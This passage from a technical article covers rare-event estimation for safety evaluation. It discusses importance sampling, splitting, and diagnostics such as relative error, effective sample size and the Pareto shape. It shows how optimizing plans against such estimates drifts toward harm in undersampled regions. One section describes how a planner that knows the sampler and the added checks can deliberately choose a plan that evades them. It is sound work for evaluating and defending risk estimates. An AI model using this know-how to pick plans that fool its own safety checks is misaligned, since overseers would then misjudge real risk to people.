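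Estimates can still be too low when the proposal is centered in the right place. In another experiment, the inputs followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the event was that their average exceeded 1.3. Choi and Glynn compared an exponential proposal with a normal one, both with mean 1.3. With the same number of draws, the normal proposal gave much lower estimates because it seldom produced the combinations of inputs that most often lead to the event.

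They also analysed an event that can occur at either end of a scale, using a proposal aimed at the more likely end. Accuracy improves with more draws, then stalls, then improves again. It stalls once the estimate for the more likely end is so precise that the unexplored end is the main source of error. The two-region example stalls in the same way at 0.2 in a million.

### How much underestimation is tolerable

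*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a short run is practically certain to report too little. Harm occurs when a standard normal variable is above 4 (a probability of about 32 in a million) or below −4.04 (about 27 in a million). A proposal centred on 4 samples the values above 4 well, but each draw has a probability of only 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of falling below −4.04. With 1,000 draws, the estimate is almost always close to 32 in a million instead of the true 58, so it misses about 46% of the harm probability.

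More draws don't help here, because it would take about 2 quadrillion draws from the proposal to reach the lower end once. Plain Monte Carlo would get within about 10% of the true value with 1.7 million draws. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes the same effect as a systematic underestimate, even though the estimator is unbiased.

Bai and colleagues call the 46% error "arguably acceptable" because the estimate still has the right order of magnitude. They found a similar shortfall in a test where the probability of harm was closer to one in a million. Harm occurs in that test if a ten-step random walk strays too far in either direction, but the proposal pushes the walk in only one. With 10,000 draws, the estimate was 1.17 in a million, while a proposal that covered both directions gave 2.26 in a million.

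Bai and colleagues' main argument for accepting such errors is that finding every failure region can be impractical. They tested a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, and estimated how often random noise in an image would make it misread the digit. After a week of computing, their search had found 100 separate points at which to aim the proposal and was still unfinished. But the estimates were nearly the same whether the proposal used one of these points or 41, and they agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever that was feasible. They also proved that if harm has a single most likely cause, a proposal aimed only at that cause becomes accurate as the harm gets rarer, as long as the number of draws stays moderate.

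There is a reasonable case for tolerating the error when someone else has already chosen the plan. An estimate of half the true probability is a small error compared with many others at this scale, and halving the risk limit would allow for it.

The case for halving the limit is weaker when an optimizer chooses the plan. If the proposal covers a share c of a plan's harm probability, a typical estimate is about c times the true value. In the random walk, c is about a half because the two directions are equally likely, but in the two-region example it is a fifth, and for another plan it could be a hundredth. Among equally dangerous plans, those with the smallest c will tend to have the lowest estimates, so the optimizer will tend to pick them. Halving the limit is enough only if the proposal covers at least half of the harm probability for every plan the optimizer might choose, and an engineer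 can't check that without looking for the regions the proposal misses.

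## Harm in regions the sampler does not visit

Changing a plan can change the share of its harm that the proposal covers. When an optimizer adjusts a plan in small steps, some adjustments make the plan safer, while others only move the harm to circumstances that the proposal rarely draws. Both kinds lower the estimate, so an optimizer that compares only estimates has no way to distinguish them and can select a dangerous plan without anyone intending it.

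### A one-sided sampler

Suppose a vehicle drives along a raised track with a drop on each side. Its plan is a number x, the position it steers for, with 0 at the centre of the track. A random disturbance u, drawn from a standard normal distribution, moves it to x + u, and it falls if x + u is outside the interval from −5 to 5. The engineer thought only of falls over the upper edge, so the proposal for u is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 5 − x, the disturbance that takes the vehicle exactly to that edge. The probability that a draw from this proposal produces a fall over the lower edge is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so in practice the estimate includes only falls over the upper edge.

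| Position x | Reported harm (per million) | True harm (per million) | True ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 3.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.019 | 3.4 | 180 |
| −1 | 0.00099 | 32 | 32,000 |

Moving x from 0 to −1 cuts the reported harm about 290-fold, from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, but raises the true harm about 55-fold, to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The first steps look harmless even to someone who knows the true figures. True harm is lowest at x = 0, so it changes slowly nearby. Moving to −0.1 raises true harm by only 13% but cuts the reported harm by 41%.

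Chance explains almost none of this mistake. With 1,000 draws at x = −1, the estimate has a relative error of only about 8% as the probability of a fall over the upper edge. A second set of draws from the same proposal would lead to the same mistake.

A risk limit does not prevent the drift if the optimizer can trade apparent safety for usefulness. Suppose that faster driving is more useful but multiplies the disturbance by the speed v. With x = 0 and a limit of one in a million on the reported harm probability, the highest allowed speed is 5/4.753, or 1.05, and the true harm probability is two in a million. With x = −1, the highest allowed speed is 6/4.753, or 1.26, and the true probability is about 770 in a million. Moving towards the lower edge therefore allows a faster plan, because the estimate omits the harm added at that edge.

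### Missing a dominating point

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* gives a general account of this error. It relies on *dominating points*, each of which is the most probable point of one part of the harmful set. If the circumstances are normal with mean λ and covariance matrix Σ, a set of points A covers the harmful set when every harmful x has some a in A with

(a − λ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0

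Geometrically, x lies on the far side of a plane through a. The points of A are dominating points if removing any one of them would leave some harm uncovered. The track has two dominating points, one at each edge. A proposal that mixes normal distributions centred on all the dominating points is efficient under fairly general conditions. The paper's Theorem 2 describes what can happen if the proposal misses one.

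In the theorem, harm occurs if a standard normal variable is at least γ or at most −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. The proposal is a normal distribution centred on γ. The theorem has two parts:

- The relative error, which this paper defines as the variance of one draw divided by the squared true probability, grows exponentially with γ.
- If the number of draws n grows only polynomially with γ, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper side alone, written Φ̄(γ). For any ε > 0, the probability that it differs from Φ̄(γ) by more than εΦ̄(γ) is of order γ/(nε²). The relative error calculated from the sample almost certainly grows only polynomially, so it looks acceptable.

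The limit of 3 on k comes from a short calculation. A draw at x has the weight exp(γ²/2 − γx), which is enormous on the lower side. The lower side's contribution to the average squared weight is

exp(γ²) × P(Z ≤ −(k − 1)γ)

where Z is standard normal. For k above 1, this behaves like exp(γ² − (k − 1)²γ²/2), while the squared harm probability behaves like exp(−γ²). Their ratio grows as long as (k − 1)² is below 4, which means k below 3.

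The theorem therefore covers both serious and trivial mistakes. If k is 2, the missed side is far less likely than the covered one, and the estimate is nearly right despite its huge theoretical variance. If k is below 1, most of the harm is on the missed side, and the estimate is too low by a factor that grows exponentially with γ². On the track, γ is 5 and k is 1 at x = 0, while γ is 6 and k is 2/3 at x = −1. When the optimizer moves from x = 0 to x = −1 to lower the reported harm, it raises γ and lowers k, and the error grows from a factor of two to a factor of 32,000.

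The paper also tested a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points and probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method fits a proposal in rounds to samples closer and closer to harm. With a single normal distribution, it found only one of the points, and its estimates were about 50% too low even though its reported relative error was mostly under 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with two normal distributions did well, but choosing two components is easy only for someone who knows there are two regions.

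### Equally likely failures at the best design

Optimization makes it more likely that several failure regions matter at once. In *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026) look for the design that is least likely to fail when manufacturing errors randomly alter it. One of their motivating cases is computer memory. A chip contains millions of cells, so the highest acceptable failure probability for a single cell is between one in a million and one in 100 million. They observe that the best design will be "trapped between d+1 equally most-probable points", where d is the number of dimensions.

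If one failure point is more probable than all the others, moving the design away from it reduces the harm. The optimizer can keep doing this until equally probable failure points surround the design. This takes two points on the track, three in a plane, and 16 in 15 dimensions. Buckingham and colleagues make this remark, without a proof, about designs chosen only for safety. A plan chosen for usefulness under a risk limit may instead be close to one failure region.

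Engineers often use first- and second-order reliability methods, which find the most probable point on the boundary of the failure region and replace the boundary with a flat or curved surface there. Buckingham and colleagues accept this approximation for many estimates of a fixed design but not for optimization. If the d + 1 regions are about equally likely, an estimate based on a single point is too low by a factor of about d + 1.

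The error can be much larger if the method does not search again for the most probable point for each plan. On the track, a new search at x = −1 finds the lower edge and gives almost exactly the right answer. A method that saves time by starting from the previous plan's point may stay at the upper edge it found at x = 0 and produce the reported figures in the table.

Samplers that adapt their proposal distribution can also miss a failure region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test with three failure regions in which a threshold controls how rare harm is. As the threshold rises, the boundary changes abruptly near the third region, and adaptive samplers easily overlook that region. An optimizer that makes plans safer also makes their failures rarer, so samplers may miss regions more often as the search goes on.

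### The score function in splitting

In splitting, a poor score function can lead all the simulations away from the main danger. Breitung (2017) constructed several examples in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*. His scores measure the remaining margin of safety, so a lower score means closer to harm. He used 500 samples at each step and kept the tenth with the lowest scores.

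In one example, a system fails if u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ falls below −4, where both are standard normal. The true failure probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from u₂. With the smaller of the two margins, 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂, as the score, splitting gave the right answer. Breitung then replaced the second margin with

1/(1 + exp(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 0.5

This is also zero at u₂ = −4, so the same circumstances count as failures. But this time the samples moved towards u₁ = 5, and the estimate was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low.

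The new margin gives almost no warning. When u₂ has gone halfway from 0 to −4, the margin has shrunk by less than 4%, so samples on their way to the main failure region look no closer to harm than the others. (The printed formula appears to lack a scaling factor. As written, the second margin never exceeds 0.5, so it would be the smaller one near the start and would lead the samples to the right region. If it is multiplied by 20, most of the early samples rank by u₁, as Breitung describes.)

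A change of plan can have the same effect as a change of score. Suppose the score for a driving policy is the distance to the nearest vehicle. One policy gets gradually closer to other cars as its camera degrades, while another keeps a normal distance until the camera fails completely and then crashes. Even if the two policies crash equally often, splitting is more likely to underestimate the second policy's crash probability, so an optimizer is more likely to choose that policy.

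Breitung's best-known objection is that splitting can miss regions where harm occurs. In another of his examples, harm occurs when the product of two standard normal variables is above 15 or below −15, which gives four mirror-image failure regions. In 50 runs, splitting found one region once, two regions 11 times, three regions 29 times and all four 9 times. Breitung concluded that missing regions might lead to systematic underestimation of the harm probability, and that combining several runs would not remove this bias.

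Because the four regions are symmetric, the count does not support that conclusion. Splitting multiplies the fractions of samples that pass each threshold, rather than adding up the probabilities of the regions it finds, and these fractions have the same expected value in every region. If every sample in one region dies out halfway through, samples in the other three take their place and pass the later thresholds at the same rate. Losing a region would matter if an engineer used the surviving samples to build a proposal for importance sampling. The runs found an average of 2.9 of the four regions, so such proposals would cover about 73% of the harm.

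### Systematic bias or rare large estimates

Losing a region does matter if it holds a small share of the samples early on but most of the harm later, as in Breitung's simplest example. In that example, harm occurs if u₁ exceeds 4 or, less probably, if u₂ exceeds 5. The score at first improves faster in the direction of u₂, and it improves quickly in the direction of u₁ only after u₁ passes 3.5.

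Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, ran splitting 100 times on this problem. In 77 runs it missed the main region and gave far too low an estimate, while the 23 runs that found it tended to overestimate. The average estimate was 24 in a million, against a reference value of 32 in a million from 100 million plain simulations. If the low runs all gave about 0.29 in a million, which is the probability that u₂ exceeds 5, then the other 23 averaged about 100 in a million, three times the reference value. Hardly any single run came close to the right answer, but the estimates vary so much that the gap between 24 and 32 is less than two standard errors, which is consistent with an unbiased method.

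The overestimates have the same cause as the high runs in the two-region example. If a region should hold one in 5,000 of the samples at an early step, most runs of 500 samples will have none there, but a run that has even one gives the region at least ten times its proper share.

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that splitting estimates are correct on average for any score function and any number of copies. Earlier proofs had assumed an ideal score, equal to the actual probability of reaching harm from the current state. The new proof applies to simulations over time, where the algorithm copies a trajectory up to a branching point and simulates the rest afresh. It does not cover the version Breitung tested, which alters fixed sets of random inputs with a random walk. Breitung fairly objected that,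 for that version, the usual arguments need very large samples and small biases might build up from step to step.

Small programming choices can also introduce a real bias. Bréhier and colleagues deliberately mishandled trajectories with tied scores, and in one test the average estimate fell from 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 86 times too low.

Even a correct program can look biased. In another experiment, Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle that moves at random between two valleys and can take an upper or a lower route. They ran splitting two million times, each with 100 copies, using the particle's horizontal position as the score. About 98% of the runs with a nonzero estimate used only the lower route, and their estimates averaged 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. About 0.08% used only the upper route and averaged 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, some 4,000 times as much. These few runs accounted for about three quarters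 of the overall average. Someone who made 100 runs would have a 92% chance of seeing none of them, and would probably conclude that the probability was about a third of its real value.

Bréhier and colleagues call this "apparent bias", a term from earlier work on splitting. The problem largely disappeared when they used distance from the starting point as the score, because about half of the runs used each route and their estimates were similar. Having two routes mattered more than the rarity of the event. In a related system with only one route, all the scores they tried gave similar fluctuations, but after a second route opened, horizontal position did much worse than the other scores. They advise trying several scores and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap, though in their hardest case six million runs were not enough.

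The proof therefore answers Breitung's claim about combined runs, at least for simulations that unfold in time, but he is right that the estimate from a typical run can be far too low. An optimizer usually makes only one or a few runs per plan. With a risk limit of one in a million, the plan in the 100-run experiment has 32 times the allowed risk, yet it would pass 77% of the time on a single run. Averaging three runs would still let it through 46% of the time, and getting this below 1% would take 18 runs.

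Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, examined a closely related sampler on a harder function, also from Breitung, which has a barrier between the starting area and the most probable failure. They compare the sampler to a search that always goes uphill on the score. Some uphill paths lead to the main failure region on the function in the 100-run experiment, but almost none do on this one. Nearly every run will therefore give a low estimate, and even thousands of runs might not include one of the large estimates that would correct the average.

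### Proposals learned from weaker agents

When failures are too rare to learn from, one can build a proposal by studying a system that fails more often. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a method of this kind in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They trained a neural network to predict failures from the starting conditions, using data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. Their sampler kept each starting condition with a probability based on the predicted failure rate (in theory, its square root).

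The method worked well in tests by Uesato and colleagues. A simulated humanoid that had learned to stand fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Estimating this rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 attempts with their method and 510,000 with plain simulation. They also used the estimates to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. After the full evaluation, plain simulation had produced no failures for 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. The learned proposal led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

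The paper's main assumption is that the final agent's failures resemble those of its predecessors, and the method is not enough if they look nothing alike. The paper also notes that small samples will often give too low an estimate if the network underestimates the risk of failure from some starting conditions, although a network trained on weaker agents tends to predict too many failures.

But training removes the failures that the weaker agents had, so new kinds of failure can make up a larger share of those that remain. In the same paper, Uesato and colleagues found some evidence of this when they restarted the final agents from the conditions that had caused failures in training. One of the five humanoid agents did not fall from any of these conditions, although it could still fall from others.

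Recent methods can work without weaker agents. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the proposal distribution from the language model itself by changing its weights until the unwanted output becomes common. They warn that this can concentrate the proposal on a few easily found failures and give others too little probability.

### Drift and deliberate evasion

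An optimizer does not need to contain a model of the sampler to produce any of these errors. On the track, a program that tries small changes to x and keeps those with lower estimates will move towards the lower edge. Such drift is often easy to detect. If nothing stops the program at x = −1, it will continue to −2, where the vehicle falls more than once in 1,000 trips and a few thousand plain simulations would almost certainly reveal the problem.

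A planner that knows the sampler can choose its plan more carefully. Suppose the engineer adds a check with 100,000 plain simulations. At x = −1, the check finds at least one fall 96% of the time. At x = −0.5, it finds none 71% of the time, although the true harm is still 3.4 in a million and the reported harm is only 0.019 in a million. A planner that knew both the proposal and the check could stop at x = −0.5. It could also jump straight to a plan that a gradual search would never reach because the plans in between have high estimates.

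Breitung's examples are closer to deliberate evasion than to drift, since he designed them to defeat a method he understood. They show how badly splitting can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary engineering problems. He describes a contest in which one side adds samples and the other responds with a harder problem, until splitting takes as much sampling as plain Monte Carlo.

The difference affects which defence to choose. A second sampler with different weaknesses will often expose drift, because the search was not selecting plans that evade that sampler. But a planner with information about both samplers can look for harm that neither is likely to draw. Plain Monte Carlo removes this option, because its chance of finding a failure depends only on the plan's harm probability under the world model and the number of runs.

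## What the variance diagnostics can and cannot detect

Engineers usually check an importance sampling estimate before using it. The usual checks take little computation because they use only the draws behind the estimate, or a few more from the same proposal. The typical run in the two-region example is a hard test for these checks. Its 1,000 draws include about 500 braking collisions and no camera collisions, and its estimate is 0.2 in a million when the true probability is 1 in a million.

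### Relative error and effective sample size

The most common check estimates the relative error from the sample itself. Let yᵢ = h(xᵢ)w(xᵢ) be the contribution of draw i, which is its weight if it ends in harm and zero if it does not. The sample relative error is

√(Σyᵢ²/(Σyᵢ)² − 1/n)

The estimated relative error is large when the proposal seldom produces harm or when the harmful draws have very unequal weights. In the run without a camera collision, the 500 nonzero contributions are all equal, so the formula gives √(1/500 − 1/1,000), or about 3%, while the true relative error for runs of this length is 253%. A single camera collision would raise the estimated error to about 98%.

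*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) warns that estimating an estimator's variance is usually harder than the original problem. The variance depends on squared weights, so rare draws with large weights affect it even more than they affect the estimate. In the example, camera collisions account for 80% of the harm probability but more than 99.99% of the variance.

Another popular check is the *effective sample size*, meant to be the number of draws from the true distribution that would be as informative as the weighted sample. The usual formula is 1/Σw̄ᵢ², where w̄ᵢ is a draw's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the approximations behind this formula and identifies several flaws. The value always lies between 1 and the number of draws, n, so it cannot reveal an infinite variance. It also ignores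 which draws end in harm. In one of the paper's examples, the proposal is the true distribution, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is n. As the harm becomes rarer, the effective sample size stays at n while the relative error of the estimated harm probability grows without limit.

The usual formula calculates the effective sample size from all the weights, so in the two-region example it can't show whether a run contains a camera collision. The harmless draws have an average weight of about 2, while a camera collision has a weight of 0.008. If the harmless weights are all equal, the effective sample size is about 500 with or without a collision. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), which estimates the probability of large financial losses, also uses all the weights.

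Elvira and colleagues suggest replacing the weights with the contributions yᵢ, which gives (Σyᵢ)²/Σyᵢ². This version falls from 500 to 1.05 if the run contains one camera collision. But it adds no information beyond the sample relative error, since its reciprocal is the squared relative error plus 1/n.

*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) introduces an "effective number of proposals" for samplers that combine several proposals, some of which may overlap or collapse onto the same region. The engineer could use it to discover that ten proposals were all producing braking collisions, but not to learn that the cameras needed checking.

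### A test that eventually passes on every problem

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a common way of using the sample variance is unsound. The test declares that an estimate has converged once

vₙ = Σyᵢ²/n² − p̂²/n

falls below a tolerance ε. Their theorem says that for every ε there is a sample size n, no larger than ε⁻² × 2^(1 + ε⁻³), at which

P(vₙ < ε) ≥ 1 − 4ε

for every proposal and every harm probability. The size n depends only on the tolerance, although some problems need far more draws than others.

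A rough argument shows why the test must pass at some n. Draws with weights much smaller than n add little to vₙ, and draws with weights much larger than n seldom occur in a run of n. So the test can keep failing as n grows only if, at every scale, weights of about the same size as n carry a noticeable share of the total. That is impossible because the shares cannot add up to more than 1.

The bound on n is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, so the theorem matters as a point of principle. For practical evidence, Chatterjee and Diaconis returned to their example of 100 coin tosses, where the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even when the actual error was large. They note that a small vₙ is necessary for convergence but not sufficient.

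For tiny probabilities, engineers divide vₙ by p̂², which gives the squared sample relative error. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that such versions have the same fault, but they have not proved it. The fault appears in the two-region example at ordinary sample sizes. If the engineer stops sampling when the relative error falls below δ, braking collisions alone will meet that condition after about 1/δ² draws. With δ = 10%, the run stops after about 100 draws and has a 99% chance of containing no camera collision. With δ = 1%, it takes about 10,000 draws, and the chance of containing no camera collision is still 37%.

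Choi and Glynn describe the same problem in terms of early stopping. The sample relative error can be small until the sampler reaches the circumstances that contribute most to the variance, which are often not the ones that contribute most to the estimate.

The stopping rule also biases the estimator downward. With δ = 10%, about 99% of runs stop at an estimate of 0.2 in a million. The other 1% draw a camera collision early, continue for roughly 640,000 draws and end near the true value of 1 in a million. The average estimate is therefore about 0.21 in a million, whereas estimates from runs of any fixed length would average the true value.

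Even the true variance would be an incomplete diagnostic, because a region that adds almost nothing to the harm probability can make the variance huge. Bai and colleagues propose complementing the variance with the probability that an estimate is close to the truth after a moderate number of draws, and they say this condition on the sample size calls for new diagnostics.

### The share of the largest weight

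Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that a check is unlikely to work if it depends on the accuracy of an importance sampling estimate. They propose a different statistic, the share of the total that comes from the single largest contribution:

Qₙ = max yᵢ / Σyᵢ

The engineer repeats the run many times, averages Qₙ to estimate its expected value qₙ, and accepts the sample size if qₙ is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the coin example, averages over 500 repeats correctly showed that short runs had not converged. In another test, using Donald Knuth's method of sampling random paths across a 10 × 10 grid, qₙ was above 0.2 with 1,000 draws and tiny with 100,000.

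A large qₙ is a reliable warning, because Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that qₙ must become small when the average error does. The constant in their bound is too vague for practical use. They proved that a small qₙ implies a small average error only under extra conditions. In their counterexample without those conditions, a proposal picks one of N points with equal probability, where one point has a weight of (N + 1)/2 and the rest have a weight of 1/2. If n is large but much smaller than N, qₙ is small even though a typical run never draws the heavy point and so misses half the total.

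The two-region example has the same structure. In the run without a camera collision, the largest share is 1/500, or 0.2%, well under the threshold. Its expected value, qₙ, is about 9%, because roughly one run in ten has a share near 98%. Enough repeats would therefore reveal the problem, but ten repeats have a 37% chance of including no camera collision. Running 500 repeats takes 500,000 draws, which is enough to estimate the harm probability with a relative error of about 11%. If the proposal hit the camera region only once in a million draws, even the exact qₙ would be about 0.3%, still below the threshold.

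These checks work better when the weights increase gradually. With the proposal that pushes 100 inputs too far towards harm, the typical estimate from 100 draws is about one-sixteenth of the true value. Every draw may end in harm, but the largest contribution is typically about 80% of the total, and the sample relative error is also about 80%. An engineer could tell from either figure that the estimate is unreliable.

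### The Pareto shape statistic

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, use the largest weights to estimate how heavy the tail is beyond them. Their method takes the largest 0.2n or 3√n weights, whichever is fewer, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution, whose density above a cut-off u is

(1/σ)(1 + k(y − u)/σ)^(−1/k − 1)

The scale is σ, and the shape k measures how slowly the tail thins out. The variance is finite if k is below 0.5 and the mean is finite if k is below 1. The method warns the user when the fitted value k̂ is above

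min(1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7)

The threshold on k is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for more than about 2,000. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) still uses this threshold. Vehtari and colleagues also give a rule of thumb for the number of draws needed, 10^(1/(1 − k)), which applies after their method has smoothed the largest weights. It gives 100 draws for k = 0.5, about 2,200 for 0.7 and 10 billion for 0.9.

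The statistic k̂ can detect unreliable estimates even when the theoretical variance is finite. In one test, the target was a normal distribution in up to 1,024 dimensions, and the proposal was a Student t distribution with slightly heavier tails. The weights had an upper bound, so their variance was finite. But in 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, and the largest weight among 10,000 draws was far below it. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws had non-negligible weights. As the dimension increased, k̂ rose above 0.7, correctly indicating that the estimates were unreliable.

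A sudden jump in the weights is harder to detect. With 1,000 draws, the method uses the 94 largest values. If the engineer applies it to the contributions yᵢ in the run without a camera collision, those 94 values are identical and there is no tail to fit. Real braking weights would vary a little. If they were spread evenly over a narrow range, k̂ would be about −1, which counts as excellent. If the engineer applies the method to all the weights, the 94 largest belong to harmless draws, with weights near 2, so the fit would leave out a camera collision even if the run contained one.

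Vehtari and colleagues accept that a thick tail can look thin in a small sample, and cite Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample. They call such cases artificial and report that, except with very small samples, they have never encountered one in their simulations or applications. That experience comes largely from Bayesian statistics, where the proposal usually approximates the whole target distribution. A plan that can fail for several unrelated reasons is more likely to have separate groups of weights, so their experience is less reassuring for harm probabilities.

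### Repeat runs and running estimates

Independent repeat runs that all use the same proposal are no more likely to sample the camera region than one long run with the same total number of draws. When ten runs of 1,000 draws all miss it, their estimates differ by only about 3%, so close agreement between runs doesn't show that they sampled the region.

Repeat runs are more useful when the sampler adapts its proposal, because separate runs may settle on different failure regions and give different estimates. They can also show when dependence between samples has made the reported relative error too small. Splitting has no weights to inspect, so repeat runs are the main check, although even thousands of them can miss a rare large estimate.

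The engineer can also plot the estimate against run length. Short runs tend to underestimate the harm probability, so an estimate that is still climbing is probably too low.

A flat running estimate is much weaker evidence. In the two-region example, the estimate stays at 0.2 in a million until the first camera collision, which takes 10,000 draws on average. If that collision comes at draw 10,000, the estimate jumps to 1.0 in a million. If it comes at draw 2,000, the estimate jumps to 4.2 in a million and then drifts down until the next collision.

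### Logarithmic relative accuracy

Choi and Glynn propose a measure of accuracy that accounts for these flat stretches. For harm that depends on the average of m independent inputs, and a run of exp(rm) draws, the *logarithmic relative accuracy* is the limit, as m grows, of

−(1/m) ln |p̂/p − 1|

If the limit is δ, the estimate's relative error is about exp(−δm), so a larger δ means a more accurate estimate.

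In their example with harm at both ends of a scale, the inputs are standard normal and harm occurs if the average is above 1 or below −1.2. The proposal shifts the mean of each input to 1, towards the more likely end. Their general formula then reduces to

LRA(r) = min{r/2, 0.22 + max(r − 2.42, 0)/2}

The term r/2 reflects ordinary sampling error at the upper end. The value 0.22, which is (1.2² − 1²)/2, reflects how much less likely the lower end is, and 2.42, which is (1 + 1.2)²/2, reflects how rarely the proposal reaches the lower end. Accuracy therefore stalls from r = 0.44, where r/2 equals 0.22, to r = 2.42.

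With 23 inputs, the harm probability is about 0.8 in a million. A direct calculation shows that the relative error falls to about 0.5% after some 200,000 draws and then stalls, because the lower end accounts for about 0.5% of the harm. Reducing the error further takes more than 10²⁴ draws. Choi and Glynn argue that most rare-event problems don't need high accuracy, and an error of 0.5% is small enough here.

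If the engineer aims the proposal at the lower end instead, the logarithmic relative accuracy is zero until r reaches 2.42. The estimate then stalls at a value nearly 190 times too small, yet the sample relative error looks about as good as before. The logarithmic relative accuracy distinguishes the two cases only because its formula uses the probability of every part of the harmful set. Choi and Glynn call it a diagnostic, but an engineer cannot calculate it from the draws alone.

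### Choosing plans by their diagnostics

Suppose that each plan gets 1,000 draws and the engineer accepts only plans with a sample relative error below 10%. The plan in the two-region example passes this filter only if its run contains no camera collision. Its average estimate, split by result, is

- 0.2 in a million in the 90.5% of runs that pass
- 8.6 in a million in the 9.5% that fail.

Together these estimates average 1 in a million, the true value. The filter removes the high estimates that made the estimator unbiased, and every remaining estimate is one-fifth of the true value.

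In the next table, the proposal hits the camera region at different rates. The true harm probability is always 1 in a million, and camera collisions account for four fifths of it.

| Chance of a camera collision per draw | True relative error | Runs that pass the filter | Average estimate in passing runs (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7% | practically all | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.004% | 0.2 |
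| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 37% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 253% | 90% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,530% | 99.9% | 0.2 |

The filter works as intended for the 1-in-10 plan, but it nearly always rejects the 1-in-100 plan, whose estimate is usually within about 25% of the truth. It also nearly always accepts the 1-in-1,000,000 plan, even though the sampler almost never finds that plan's main danger. So moving a plan's harm to regions the proposal rarely samples both lowers the plan's estimate and helps it pass the filter.

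Adding the filter to a risk limit does not make the two-region plan any less likely to pass. With a limit of 0.5 in a million, the same runs pass both.

The filter becomes harmful if the engineer discards a high-variance run as unreliable and starts again with new random numbers, because the plan then has a 99% chance of passing within two attempts. Keeping the first run and adding more draws to it avoids this. The filter is also harmful when the optimizer subtracts a penalty for estimated harm, because the average penalty is correct only if the few very high estimates are included.

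### Checks that use outside information

A check can reveal a region with no draws only if it uses information from outside the sample. For example, probabilities under the world model add up to 1, so the average of all the weights, including those of harmless draws, should be close to 1. This check can reveal a proposal that misses a large share of the world model's probability. But missing the camera region lowers the average by only 0.8 in a million, far too little to notice.

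Plain Monte Carlo and a second proposal can both reach regions that the first proposal undersamples. The table gives the number of draws each check needs for about a 99% chance of revealing the camera region. For most checks, revealing it means drawing at least one camera collision.

| Check | Information from outside the visited regions | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error, effective sample size, largest share or Pareto shape, calculated from the contributions yᵢ | None | 46,000 |
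| Repeat runs with the same proposal | None | 46,000 in total |
| Trend of the running estimate | None | 46,000 |
| Average of all the weights | Total probability is 1 | More than a trillion |
| Plain Monte Carlo | Draws from the world model itself | 5.8 million |
| Second proposal in which half the draws end in camera collisions | Knowledge that cameras can fail | 7 |
| Logarithmic relative accuracy | Probability of every part of the harmful set | None, but the engineer must already know about the region |

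## Estimators built to find missed regions or err on the high side

An optimizer determines which plans an estimator must evaluate, so the estimator's average performance on typical plans is a poor guide to its error on the plan the optimizer selects. It is better to judge the estimator by what holds for every plan the optimizer could choose. Cross-entropy and splitting work on any plan without knowledge of its structure, but Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, point out that the evidence for these methods' efficiency is empirical and that they lack a full guarantee. A stronger guarantee requires more draws or an assumption about where harm can occur.

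### Mixing in the world model

The simplest protection is to take a share α of the draws from the world model itself and the rest from the engineer's proposal g. This is a *defensive mixture*, with density

αf(x) + (1 − α)g(x)

The first term alone is αf(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. It follows that the average squared contribution of a draw is at most p/α, and the relative error of n draws is at most about

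1/√(αnp)

This is the relative error of plain Monte Carlo with αn draws. It holds for every plan and every g, so the optimizer cannot find a plan on which the estimator does worse.

The bound matters most when the original weights are huge. At position −1 on the track, the one-sided proposal gives a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁸ to a draw that just reaches the lower edge, and such a draw practically never occurs. With α = 0.1, the weight drops to 10 and the mixture produces falls over the lower edge about 3 times in a million draws. If a run of 1,000 draws contains one, the estimate jumps to about 0.01 and the plan fails any sensible risk limit. But 99.7% of such runs contain none and give an estimate near zero. It takes about 1.5 million draws to have a 99% chance of seeing a fall over the lower edge.

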